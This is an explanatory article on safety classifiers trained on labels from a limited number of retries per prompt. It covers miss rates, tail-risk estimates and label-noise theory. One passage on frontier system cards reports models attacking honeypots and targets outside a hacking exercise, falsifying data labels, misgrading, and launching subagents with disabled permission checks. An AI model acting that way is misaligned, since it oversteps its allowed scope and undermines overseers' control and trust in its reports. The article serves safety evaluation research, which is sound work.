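# Safety classifiers trained on a limited number of retries, and whether label corrections can fix them

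## What is a finite-retry label?

A finite-retry label, written s, is 1 if a large language model fails a safety test at least once in k runs of the same prompt, and 0 if none of the runs fail. Developers test models for safety by sending them prompts, such as a request for help with fraud or a dangerous request framed as fiction. A *judge*, usually another language model and sometimes a person, decides whether each response counts as a failure. Some testers run each prompt several times because a model can respond to it in different ways. They use the resulting labels to score models. The labels can also be used to train a classifier, a smaller program that predicts failures without running the tests again.

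A prompt that shows no failures in testing can still make the model fail. If it causes a failure once in a thousand runs, ten runs will nearly always show none, and the prompt will enter the training data as "safe". Whether anyone can correct such labels without running many more tests depends first on exactly what the label measures.

### Why a prompt has a failure probability

A language model writes its response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A token's probability is exp(z/T) divided by the sum of exp(z/T) over all tokens, where T is the temperature. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly over the tokens. The software then draws a token at random from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Many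 systems also exclude unlikely tokens, either by keeping a fixed number of the most probable ones (top-k sampling, whose k is unrelated to the number of retries) or by keeping the smallest set whose combined probability reaches a given threshold (top-p sampling). *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), for instance, samples ten responses per prompt at temperature 1.0, with a top-k of 50 and a top-p of 0.9.

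One different token sampled early in a response can change everything after it, even at a low temperature. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) ran the 5,694 prompts of AIRBench, a safety benchmark built around risk categories from regulations and company policies, in two separate rounds at temperature 0.2. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it matched 28,470 pairs of responses to the same prompt, and only 181 were identical. For Gemma 3n E4B, the count was 11.

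Most of these differences are matters of wording, and the judge's verdict survives them. Sometimes it does not. The failure probability p of a prompt is the total probability of all the responses that the judge would call failures:

p = Σ P(response | prompt), summed over the failing responses.

The probability p depends on the prompt, the model, the sampling settings and the judge. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* (2026) found that models with comparable benchmark scores can have substantially different failure probabilities across prompts and temperatures. Under greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable token, so the model gives the same response every time, apart from small numerical differences in the hardware. In that case p is 0 or 1 and a single run is enough to determine it, but the result doesn't establish p for a product that samples.

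*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) sampled 64 responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct at temperature 1 for each of 5,000 adversarial prompts. Nearly half of the prompts (2,388) had no fixed verdict, because the model failed in some responses but not in others. It never failed on 2,607 prompts and failed every time on 5.

### The miss rate

Take a prompt with failure probability p and run it k times. A single run passes with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, the probability that all of them pass is the product of k such terms:

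miss rate = (1 − p)^k

The detection probability e is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the complement of the miss rate. A hidden failure is a prompt that can fail but did not fail in any of its k runs. The table gives the miss rate for three values of p.

| Failure probability p | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59.0% | 34.9% | 0.003% |
| 0.01 | 95.1% | 90.4% | 36.6% |
| 0.001 | 99.5% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

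Doubling the budget from five runs to ten helps a good deal with prompts that fail one time in ten, but hardly at all with rarer failures. When p is small, (1 − p)^k is close to exp(−pk), so the chance of seeing no failures depends mainly on the product pk. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, exp(−pk) has to fall to 0.05, which happens when pk reaches ln 20, or about 3. As a rule of thumb, this takes 3/p runs: 30 for p = 0.1, 300 for p = 0.01 and 3,000 for p = 0.001. (The exact numbers are 29, 299 and 2,995.) By the same calculation, five clean runs cannot exclude, at the 95% level, a failure probability as high as 45%, and 64 clean runs cannot exclude one of 4.5%.

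The formula assumes that retries are independent, but the way a tester runs the prompts can easily break that assumption. *Which Words a Model Fears* fixes the random seed for each prompt and condition, so a second pass regenerates the same responses. This helps reproducibility, but repeating the pass would add nothing to k. Broadwater and Broadwater compared their two rounds response by response to confirm that the second was not a copy of the first. The formula also assumes that the judge's verdicts are correct, which is not always true.

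### Classifiers trained on repeated runs

Most testers can't run every new prompt three thousand times, which is the reason to use a classifier. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) describes a method that does many runs up front on a training set, then trains a forecaster to approximate the same statistics from a single observed run.

Some of these classifiers use only the prompt as input. Broadwater and Broadwater built one with k = 5, training a decision-tree model to predict failure from each prompt's embedding (a list of 1,024 numbers that encodes its meaning) and 35 simple text features. They then used the model's scores to identify which prompts with five clean runs were most worth running 150 more times. They call prompts with five clean runs "unresolved", which describes a label of 0 more accurately than "safe" does.

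Probes read the model's internal activity instead. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, trained a small network on a language model's hidden states to predict, before a response is finished, whether the full text will be safe. Their training data came from 5,000 prompts per dataset, with 24 responses to each prompt for one dataset and 16 for the two others. Many probes are trained on far fewer responses per prompt. Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, used greedy decoding throughout, so in effect k = 1. *ForeSight* (2026) also records one full response per prompt; three judge models label it, and the main experiments keep only the responses on which all three agree. If the single response is randomly sampled, the miss rate is 1 − p, so a prompt that fails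 three times in ten will be labeled 0 seven times in ten.

A related problem arises with guard models, which screen prompts or responses and block the harmful ones. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) assembled 41,944 prompt-response pairs from seven models. Only 8.5% of the prompts drew a harmful response from any model, and only 3.5% of those prompts drew one from all seven. Guards reached an average precision of up to 0.885 (1 is perfect) when they saw both the prompt and the response, but only 0.05 to 0.51 when they saw the prompt alone. Much of what determines the outcome is therefore missing from the prompt, and a label that pools the seven models into "some model failed" would hide this, much as a label that pools k retries does.

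None of these classifiers trains on a pooled label with k above 1. Broadwater and Broadwater enter each prompt five times, once with each run's outcome, and Einbinder and colleagues also label every response separately. A probe can also learn a rate directly. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which predicts task success rather than safety, trains some of its probes on success rates and others on a single right-or-wrong outcome. Pooled labels do appear in scoring. Broadwater and Broadwater count a prompt as failing at a given depth if any of its runs scores 1, and *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) counts a prompt as refused only if the model refuses on every attempt.

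That last paper defends its rule as a strict lower bound on the model's robustness. This is right if robustness means the refusal rate per attempt. But further attempts could only shrink the set of prompts that the model has refused every time, so the figure is too high as an estimate of how many it would always refuse. A benchmark's pass-or-fail column can easily be reused to train a classifier, and the training labels then contain the same overestimate.

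### What would a true label be?

Whether a 0 is wrong depends on how the correct label is defined. There are three candidate definitions, and they give different labels for many prompts.

The most natural definition of "unsafe", that a prompt can *ever* produce a failure (p > 0), covers nearly every prompt when the model samples its responses. Softmax gives every token with a finite score a positive probability at each step. The probability of a particular 200-token harmful response is the product of 200 such numbers, so it may be extremely small but is never zero, even if the prompt asks for the capital of France. Top-k and top-p sampling do set some token probabilities to exactly zero, so a few prompts may be truly safe. But a failure needs only one harmful sequence with nonzero probability, and nobody can check all the sequences. Under this definition, a classifier that labeled every prompt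 "can fail" would almost always be right, but it would be useless.

Data cannot prove that a prompt's chance of failure is above zero when no failure has been observed, but the data of Gupta and colleagues suggest that it is for many such prompts. They ranked the 2,388 prompts with mixed outcomes by how often the model failed. In the easier half, 39% had failed exactly once in 64 runs. A prompt with a 1/64 chance of failing has about a 37% chance of passing all 64 runs, so the 2,607 prompts with no failures probably include many of the same kind. Einbinder and colleagues assume, for one of their proofs, that every prompt's chance of a safe response lies strictly between 0 and 1. Other work measures very small probabilities. For example, the post *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* estimates how often Qwen 3 4B shows rare harmful behaviours, using a thirtieth of the runs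 that plain sampling would need.

Research on AI agents has met the same problem. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, ran an agent on 40 office and programming tasks, five to ten times each, and modelled how its risk level changes from step to step. Because of how they set up the model, every agent in it eventually reaches a violation with probability 1, even though only 4 of the 90 runs on system administration tasks ended in one. Predicting whether an agent would ever reach a violation would therefore give the same answer for risky and harmless tasks, so they predicted violations within a fixed number of steps.

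A second possible target is that p exceeds some threshold, say 0.01. Both classes then have members, though someone has to choose the threshold and justify it. The finite-retry label can err in both directions on this target. A prompt with p = 0.001 is below the threshold and should get a 0, but it gets a 1 about 9.5% of the time with 100 runs and about 63% of the time with 1,000. As long as a single failure is enough for a 1, adding retries reduces missed failures but increases false alarms. A tester who cares about a threshold should count the failures and compare the count with k.

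The remaining candidate is whether the prompt will fail at least once in deployment, over the N times that users run it or prompts like it, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) draws the same distinction for attackers, between success in one attempt and success in up to N. For a prompt with p = 0.001, ten test runs will show no failures 99% of the time, while 10,000 deployed runs will almost always produce at least one. Strictly, this target is an event and not a property of the prompt, since two prompts with the same p can have different outcomes. In practice it works like a threshold on p that depends on traffic, because a failure becomes more likely than not once p passes roughly 0.7/N, which is 0.0007 for a thousand runs and 0.0000007 for a million.

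The finite-retry label is a correct sample of the deployment target when N = k. The error comes from testing with k = 10 and deploying at N = 10,000, or from reading a label of 0 as "this prompt cannot fail".

Two families of methods are meant to correct the labels without more runs. Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning trains a classifier on data in which some examples are known positives and the rest may be positive or negative. Here it would treat a 1 as a confirmed failure and a 0 as "unknown", and use an estimated detection probability to calculate how many of the unknowns are positives.

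Missing-data methods assume that every prompt has a true status, which testing sometimes fails to record. Data are harder to handle when they are missing not at random (MNAR), meaning that the chance of a value going unrecorded depends on the value itself. Retries look very much like this case, because a prompt's p determines how likely its failures are to stay hidden.

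## How many failures do finite-retry labels miss?

Five runs per prompt missed about half of the prompts that failed at least once in 150 runs for Qwen 2.5 7B, and about three quarters for Gemma 3n E4B. Broadwater and Broadwater obtained these results in September 2026 from two separate rounds of AIRBench, one with 5 runs of each of the 5,694 prompts and one with 150. For Qwen, 771 prompts failed at least once in the short round and 1,554 in the long one. For Gemma, the count rose from 84 to 290. Because the rounds were independent, 7 Qwen prompts and 8 Gemma prompts failed in the short round but passed all 150 runs of the long one.

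Of the 4,923 Qwen prompts with no failures in five runs, 790 failed in the long round, so by that standard 16.0% of the 0 labels were wrong. For Gemma, it was 214 of 5,610, or 3.8%. Gemma's rate is lower only because so few of its prompts failed at all. Of the prompts that failed in the long round, the five runs missed 51% for Qwen and 74% for Gemma. Gemma's failures were harder to catch because its failing prompts failed less often, in about 12% of the 150 runs on average, compared with 28% for Qwen.

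Broadwater and Broadwater also ran Qwen on each of the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark five times, then another twenty times. They did this with and without a system prompt telling the model to refuse such requests. The table gives the counts under StrongREJECT's own rubric. Under the judge used for AIRBench, the counts rose from 36 to 57 without the system prompt and from 4 to 6 with it.

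| Test | Runs per prompt | Prompts that failed | Responses that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRBench, Qwen | 5, then 150 | 771, then 1,554 | 7.50%, then 7.54% |
| AIRBench, Gemma | 5, then 150 | 84, then 290 | 0.63% both times |
| StrongREJECT, Qwen, no safety prompt | 5, then 25 | 34, then 50 | 5.9%, then 6.0% |
| StrongREJECT, Qwen, safety prompt | 5, then 25 | 8, then 16 | 1.0%, then 1.3% |

### Why the average rate stays the same

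With more runs per prompt, the number of failing AIRBench prompts doubled or tripled, while the share of failing responses barely changed. Every run of a given prompt has the same probability p of failing, so the expected share of failing responses is the average of p over all prompts, however many times each is run. A prompt counts as failing if any of its k runs fails, so the expected number of failing prompts is the sum of 1 − (1 − p)^k over all prompts, which grows with k.

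Suppose 100 prompts each fail 2% of the time. Five runs per prompt produce 500 responses, with about 10 failures spread over about 10 prompts. With 150 runs per prompt, there are 15,000 responses and about 300 failures, and about 95 prompts have at least one. The observed failure rate is about 2% in both cases. A developer can therefore get a good estimate of the average rate from five runs per prompt, but labels made from those runs miss about 90 of the 100 failing prompts.

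*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), an earlier paper by one of the same authors, describes the effect differently. Broadwater first ran about 225 AIRBench prompts three times each at temperature 0 on four models, including GPT-4o, much as a standard benchmark would. In 81.7% of the prompt-model pairs, none of the three runs failed. He then ran the same prompts 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. Prompts that had looked safe in the first three runs often failed, and failure rates differed by up to a factor of two between models with similar benchmark scores.

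Broadwater also reports that the estimated failure probability rose with the number of runs before levelling off. If the runs are independent, the expected estimate is p however many there are, so it should not rise. The flat rates in the later AIRBench study are also evidence against a rise. More likely, the number of prompts with at least one failure rose.

### Errors by the judge

Some of the newly found failures may be the judge's mistakes. In the AIRBench study, one author scored 200 responses by hand and agreed with the automated judge on 80.0% of them. The author found about a fifth of the responses flagged by the judge acceptable, and the judge missed about a quarter of the responses the author counted as failures.

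False alarms matter more as k grows, because a single one changes a prompt's label to 1. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe response in 3,000, 150 runs would mark as failing about 5% of the prompts that always get safe responses. On AIRBench that would be about 280 prompts, nearly Gemma's whole count but less than a fifth of Qwen's. The hand-scored sample doesn't establish the real false-alarm rate, because a human scored nearly half of its responses as failures, a far higher share than in the full test. The doubling for Qwen is therefore better supported than the tripling for Gemma.

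### How often a single run gives the wrong verdict

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured a different kind of error, in which the same request gets different labels when it is sampled again. The study ran 876 harmful requests through four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, for 20 responses per request and model. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one label. The average across models was 24.9%, which fell to 17.8% when partial compliance counted as unsafe and to 11.4% when it counted as safe.

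For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen compared the verdict from a single run with the majority verdict. The two disagreed on 7.5% of requests when he pooled all temperatures. When he held the temperature fixed and took the majority over its five seeds, they disagreed on 1.3% of requests at temperature 0, 4.9% at 0.3, 7.2% at 0.7 and 9.7% at 1.0. Based on these results, he advises one run with greedy decoding, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when pooling temperatures.

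This advice does not carry over to finite-retry labels, because a majority verdict records what the model usually does, not whether it ever fails. A request that the model complies with in 3 runs out of 20 counts as a refusal in Larsen's reference labels, yet it fails 15% of the time. Three runs of such a request would show no failure 61% of the time, and the majority rule would count that result as correct. Five or twenty runs are also too few to reveal a failure rate of one in a thousand, and the single run being checked is itself one of the runs used to determine the majority.

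Larsen also calculated how many attempts an attacker would need to get a first full compliance, and found a median of two. But he could do this only for requests that had produced a full compliance within 20 runs, so the median leaves out the rarest failures.

The instability varied widely by topic. When he sorted the requests by keyword, 89% of the 112 copyright requests fell below his stability threshold of 16 out of 20 responses with the same label, but none of the 15 self-harm requests did. Labels based on a fixed number of runs will therefore be wrong much more often for some topics than for others.

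### Tail risk in prompts that look safe

For at least some models, drawing many more samples finds failures on most of the prompts that look safe. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent the 313 StrongREJECT requests to five models without any jailbreak, once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1.0. Llama-3.1-8B's greedy response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful response over 10,000 samples. The share rose from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4 and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B. The order of the models also depended on the number of samples. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request it responded harmfully to more.

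False alarms could also inflate these counts. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 safe responses, with the errors spread evenly, it would mark 63% of perfectly safe prompts as failing. But it marked only 17.9% of requests as failing for Olmo-3-7B, so an evenly spread error rate for that model can be at most about one in 50,000. Unless the judge wrongly flags the other models' safe responses much more often, false alarms cannot account for most of the failures found in Llama and Qwen.

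These figures overstate the effect of extra runs alone, because the temperature changed along with the number of samples. For a rough comparison, the StrongREJECT test by Broadwater and Broadwater used the same requests and the same Qwen model at temperature 0.2. Without a safety prompt, 11% of the requests had failed after 5 runs and 16% after 25. The two studies used different judges, so their percentages can't be combined into one curve, but they suggest that a large part of the rise to 64% comes from failures too rare to show up in 25 runs.

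### What zero failures can rule out

The 3/p rule of thumb also works in reverse. If none of n independent runs fails, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n (the exact value is 1 − 0.05^(1/n)).

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) argue in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that seeing no failures in a test does not establish a failure rate of zero. They give the example of a version of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to write safer code for comparing secret tokens. In 2,000 runs each, both the original and the fine-tuned model typically produced no insecure code, so the test could not show whether the fine-tuning had helped. Showing that it had took a few hundred thousand runs. They also cite a test in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini did no misgrading in 2,800 runs.

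Frontier developers now report many results of this kind. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model never attacked a *honeypot*, a vulnerable service planted outside its assigned task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 55.4% of runs. OpenAI cautions that this result does not establish that the model would respect every boundary in real use. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found no falsified data labels in 20,000 control runs. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks and found no misbehaviour at its highest severity level, though 34 tasks (0.063%) reached the level below.

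| Result with no failures | Runs | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| One AIRBench prompt in the long round | 150 | 2.0% |
| Insecure code from Qwen3-8B | 2,000 | 0.15% |
| Misgrading by o4-mini | 2,800 | 0.11% |
| One StrongREJECT request | 10,000 | 0.030% |
| False labels from GPT-6 Astra, control runs | 20,000 | 0.015% |
| Highest-severity misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra | 54,218 | 0.0055% |

Even the last bound would allow 55 such events in a million similar tasks. It also applies only to the average across tasks. OpenAI sampled one new response for each task, so a type of task that always went wrong could go unnoticed if it made up one task in 50,000. The bounds in the first and fourth rows apply to a single prompt, but a benchmark has thousands of prompts, and 5% of those whose failure rate equals the bound would still pass every run.

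In Apollo's main test, a smaller sample could easily have produced another zero. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had given Astra only 100 runs, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no failures.

Some of Anthropic's published rates are even lower. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the company's system card for those models, mentions that Mythos 5.1 launched subagents with disabled permission checks less than 0.01% of the time. Even after 100 runs, a prompt with a 0.01% chance of failure would have a label of 0 in 99 cases out of 100.

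### Misses that more runs would not fix

Some failures stay hidden because the test conditions differ from real use, and a larger k then helps little or not at all. For example, users may use the model at a higher temperature than the test did. Larsen found that 5.1% of the requests to Llama 3.1 8B changed label between seeds at temperature 0, compared with 23.6% at temperature 1.0. In Broadwater's calibration runs on Gemma, the failure rate per response rose from about 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at 1.0.

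Higher temperatures do not always mean more failures, though. In Larsen's study, the rate of full compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, possibly because the responses became less coherent. A prompt whose most likely response is harmful will fail almost every time at temperature 0 but may often pass at a higher temperature.

Repeated runs at temperature 0 still add some information. Llama gave identical text under all five seeds for 73.4% of the requests, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. The text probably varied because of rounding differences in the hardware. Some label changes came from the judge alone, which gave different verdicts on identical text for 9 of Qwen's requests.

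The choice of prompts can matter far more than depth or temperature. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the StrongREJECT requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective as attacks. They estimated the failure probabilities with importance sampling, which needs fewer runs to measure rare events. One request, about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, had an estimated failure probability of 0.00000013 on Llama-3.1-8B. The estimate for its most harmful rewording was 0.28. Ten runs of that rewording would include at least one failure 96% of the time, while the original request would need about 23 million runs for a similar chance.

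The UK AI Security Institute found the same sensitivity in GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI. In simulated hacking exercises, the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, the model did so in 2 of 500 runs. Five runs would miss the behaviour about half the time with the first wording and 98% of the time with the second.

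A test can miss rare failures even when the model's responses have no randomness. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used greedy decoding throughout and measured how often randomly generated prompts triggered extremely long or repetitive output. Retrying a prompt would have revealed almost nothing new, because all the risk they measured came from the choice of prompt. Their estimates varied substantially with how they generated the prompts.

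## What does a classifier learn from finite-retry labels?

A classifier trained with log loss on finite-retry labels learns the chance that a prompt fails at least once in k runs, averaged over prompts with the same classifier inputs. If those inputs determine each prompt's failure probability p, the classifier ranks prompts correctly, but its scores are on the wrong scale for deployment. Otherwise, the ranking can be wrong too.

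### From log loss to a chance of failing

Log loss penalises a classifier according to the probability h that it gave to a failure. The penalty is −log h if the label turns out to be 1 and −log(1 − h) if it is 0. Take all the prompts with the same features x, and let q be the share of them labelled 1. The average penalty on these prompts is

−q log h − (1 − q) log(1 − h).

The derivative of the expected log loss with respect to h is −q/h + (1 − q)/(1 − h), which is zero only when h = q, so the best prediction is the true share of 1s. Any other prediction increases the expected loss. *Surrogate regret bounds for generalized classification performance metrics* (2015) gives the increase as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between q and h, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Loss functions whose expected value is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability are called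 proper, and *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) studies them. The hinge loss used in support vector machines is not proper, so their scores are not estimates of q.

It remains to find q. A prompt with failure probability p gets a 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Prompts with the same features may have different values of p, so the share of 1s among them is the average of this expression:

q_k(x) = 1 − E[(1 − p)^k given x]

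With k = 1 this reduces to the average failure probability, E[p given x]. Broadwater and Broadwater trained their classifier on the outcome of each run separately, so this is its target. They use its scores only to rank prompts, not as calibrated probabilities. If they had pooled each prompt's five outcomes into one label, the target would have been q_5.

The derivation assumes unlimited training prompts and a model flexible enough to represent q_k. A less flexible model, such as a linear one, would learn the closest function it can represent. If each prompt still gets only k runs, adding prompts brings a flexible classifier closer to q_k, but not to q_N, the chance of failing in N deployed runs.

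### Right order, wrong scale

If the features determine p, there is no average to take, and the score is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Both this score and the chance of failing in deployment, 1 − (1 − p)^N, rise with p, so they put prompts in the same order.

The AUC, a common measure of ranking, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It depends only on the order of the scores, so replacing q_N with q_k would leave it unchanged. But the scores are very different, as the table shows for k = 5 and N = 1,000.

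| Failure probability p | Score at k = 5 | Chance of failing in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.97 | almost 1 |
| 0.13 | 0.50 | almost 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.049 | almost 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.63 |
| 0.0007 | 0.0035 | 0.50 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.10 |

Many classifiers flag an example when its score passes 0.5. At k = 5, that happens only when p is above 1 − 0.5^(1/5), or about 0.13. A prompt with p = 0.12 would fail about 120 times in 1,000 deployed runs, but the classifier would not flag it. To flag every prompt that is more likely than not to fail at least once in 1,000 deployed runs, the developer would have to lower the cutoff to about 0.0035, which is the score of a prompt with p of about 0.0007. For 10,000 deployed runs, the cutoff would have to be about 0.00035.

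The classifier is correct to give such a prompt a score of 0.0035, which is the chance of seeing a failure in five runs. Reading that score as the chance of a failure in deployment is a mistake. If the features determine p, the developer can recover p from the score by inverting the formula.

### When similar prompts fail at different rates

A classifier's features rarely determine p exactly. For example, if they mainly capture a prompt's topic, the classifier would give similar scores to all of Angell and colleagues' rewordings of one request, even though those rewordings can have very different failure probabilities.

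In this example, the classifier can tell two groups of prompts apart but cannot distinguish between prompts in the same group. In group A, every prompt has p = 0.01. In group B, 5% of the prompts have p = 0.5 and the rest never fail. The table gives the share of prompts in each group that fail at least once in a given number of runs. The classifier learns this share as its score for the group when the labels are based on that many runs.

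| Runs per prompt | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.044 |
| 5 | 0.049 | 0.048 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.05 |

With three retries, group B gets the higher score, even though 63% of the prompts in group A fail at least once over 100 deployed runs, compared with 5% of those in group B. Three runs expose seven in eight of the prompts in B that can fail, but almost none of the failures in A. Inverting the formula would not help, since it would predict that 77% of the prompts in B fail within 100 runs.

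In this example, five retries restore the right order by a small margin. Rarer failures require more retries. If every prompt in group A had p = 0.001, group B would have the higher score until k reached 52, even though 63% of the prompts in A would fail within 1,000 runs.

Whether B's higher score is a mistake depends on what the developer wants to prevent. If users ran 1,000 prompts from each group 100 times, group A would produce about 1,000 failing responses from 634 prompts, and group B would produce about 2,500, all from 50 prompts. A developer who wants to reduce the total number of harmful responses should look at B first. But the ranking is wrong for a developer who wants to know which prompts will ever fail in deployment, which is what finite-retry labels are usually meant to capture.

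The reversal occurs because the chance of at least one failure rises less steeply as p increases. By Jensen's inequality, spreading p out around the same average lowers that chance, and the reduction can become very large as k grows. The average p in group B is 0.025. If every prompt in B had exactly that value, 7.3% would fail within three runs, compared with the actual 4.4%. Within 100 runs, 92% would fail, compared with the actual 5%.

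Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, give a condition that rules out a reversal. They study how often language models solve mathematics problems within k attempts, but the same formula applies to failures. Let G(τ) be the share of prompts with p of at least τ. The share that fail within k runs is then a weighted average of G over all thresholds:

∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) G(τ) dτ, from τ = 0 to 1.

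The average threshold under these weights is 1/(k + 1), which is 0.25 for three runs and about 0.01 for 100. If one group's share of prompts above the threshold is at least as large as the other's at every threshold, its score is also at least as high at every k. Groups A and B do not meet this condition, because all of A's prompts but only 5% of B's have p of at least 0.01, and only B has prompts with p above 0.01.

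### Have such reversals been observed?

Researchers have measured reversals in mathematics by comparing a language model before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards correct answers. The trained model often does better than the original with one attempt per problem but worse with many. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore reports results for several numbers of attempts, up to 256.

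But many of the published reversals may be noise. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested nine public RLVR models at standard limits on response length. Only one had both a statistically supported lead over its base model at small k and a supported loss at larger k. It met that standard narrowly, and no longer met it after a correction for testing several models. On 1,060 new competition problems with a longer limit, two small models showed a real reversal. One, DeepScaleR-1.5B, was ahead of its base model for up to 10 attempts and behind it from 61 to 128. Two larger models showed no supported loss.

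Yang traces the reversals to the same kind of spread as in group B. The base model solved two of the problems equally often, in 14 of 128 attempts each. A trained model solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. The same split appeared in both halves of the attempts, so it was not due to chance. Across the model pairs, training raised the success rate on most hard problems but reduced it to almost zero on a small minority, and those problems caused the loss at large k. This comparison is between two models on the same problems, whereas a safety classifier compares different prompts on one model. It still shows that items that look equally difficult can have very different success rates.

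The evidence from safety testing is less direct and more encouraging. Broadwater and Broadwater took the AIRBench prompts that had five clean runs and compared their classifier's ranking of them with the results of the 150-run round. In the top tenth of the ranking, 40.8% of prompts failed in that round for Qwen and 7.1% for Gemma, about 2.5 and 1.9 times the rates among all the prompts with five clean runs. If most prompts were like those in groups A and B, the ranking would have done worse than chance, because a classifier trained on single runs would rank group B first. After five clean runs, only about one in 600 group B prompts could still fail, while 78% of group A prompts would fail within 150 runs.

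On AIRBench, prompts that look likely to have a high failure rate also tend to have more of the hidden failures. But the top tenth contained only 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures and 18.7% of Gemma's, so the features leave much of the variation in p unexplained. The test also doesn't measure failures too rare to appear in 150 runs, and the order could be different for those.

### When label noise preserves the order

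Research on label noise, meaning training labels that are sometimes wrong, gives a general test for when the ranking survives. Let the true label be 1 if a prompt fails at least once in N runs, and count the k test runs among the N. A label of 1 is then always right, and only the 0s can be wrong. For prompts with features x,

q_k(x) = e(x) · q_N(x),

where e(x) is the detection probability, here the share of prompts failing within N runs that have already failed within k. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-Unlabeled Data with Confidence*, use the same equation for any data in which some positives lack a label.

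The product keeps the order if e(x) never falls as q_N(x) rises, meaning that groups of prompts that are more likely to fail are also at least as easy to catch. He, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Instance-Dependent PU Learning by Bayesian Optimal Relabeling*, build their method on a version of this assumption. They reason that positives close to the boundary between the classes are harder to recognise, and show that the labels then lower every score without changing the order.

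When the features determine p, finite-retry labels meet the condition, because the detection probability rises steadily with p, from k/N for the rarest failures towards 1 for the most frequent. Groups A and B violate it. With k = 3 and N = 100, A has a true probability of 0.63 and a detection probability of 0.047, while B has a true probability of 0.05 and a detection probability of 0.875. A's true probability is nearly 13 times B's, but B's detection probability is nearly 19 times A's, so the finite-retry labels rank B above A.

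Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove a broader result that also allows for false 1s. In one of their examples, the only errors are false 0s, as here, but the miss rate rises from 0 to one half as the true probability rises to one half. The observed probability peaks at about 0.27 when the true probability is 0.42, then falls to 0.25 as the true probability reaches 0.5, so more dangerous prompts get lower scores in that range.

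Their theory also explains the problem with cutoffs. A cutoff of 0.5 on the observed score still separates the examples correctly when errors are equally likely in both directions, but when only the 0s can be wrong, a cutoff of t on the true probability becomes e(x) · t on the observed score. For the prompt with an even chance of failing in 1,000 runs, e is about 0.007 at k = 5, so a cutoff of 0.5 becomes the 0.0035 found above. If e(x) differs between groups with the same true probability, no single cutoff on the observed score is right for all of them.

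Even when the noisy labels preserve the order, a small ranking error on them can be a large one on the true labels. Under that order condition, Menon and colleagues bound how many times larger the error can be, and the bound grows as the lowest detection probability shrinks. With Qwen's AIRBench counts, and failure within 150 runs as the true label, the error can be at most about 18 times as large.

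A medical example shows how the condition can fail in practice. Hospital records often count untested patients as healthy. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) analyses what happens when doctors test one group of patients less than another at the same level of risk. In a simplified model where the groups differ only in how common high-risk patients are, testing the high-risk group less can make the classifier rank one group's patients less accurately than the other's, but testing the low-risk group less does not. The paper notes that differences in test accuracy between groups have the same effect as differences in testing rates. A safety test runs every prompt the same number of times, but the same k is a much weaker test for a group whose failures are rare.

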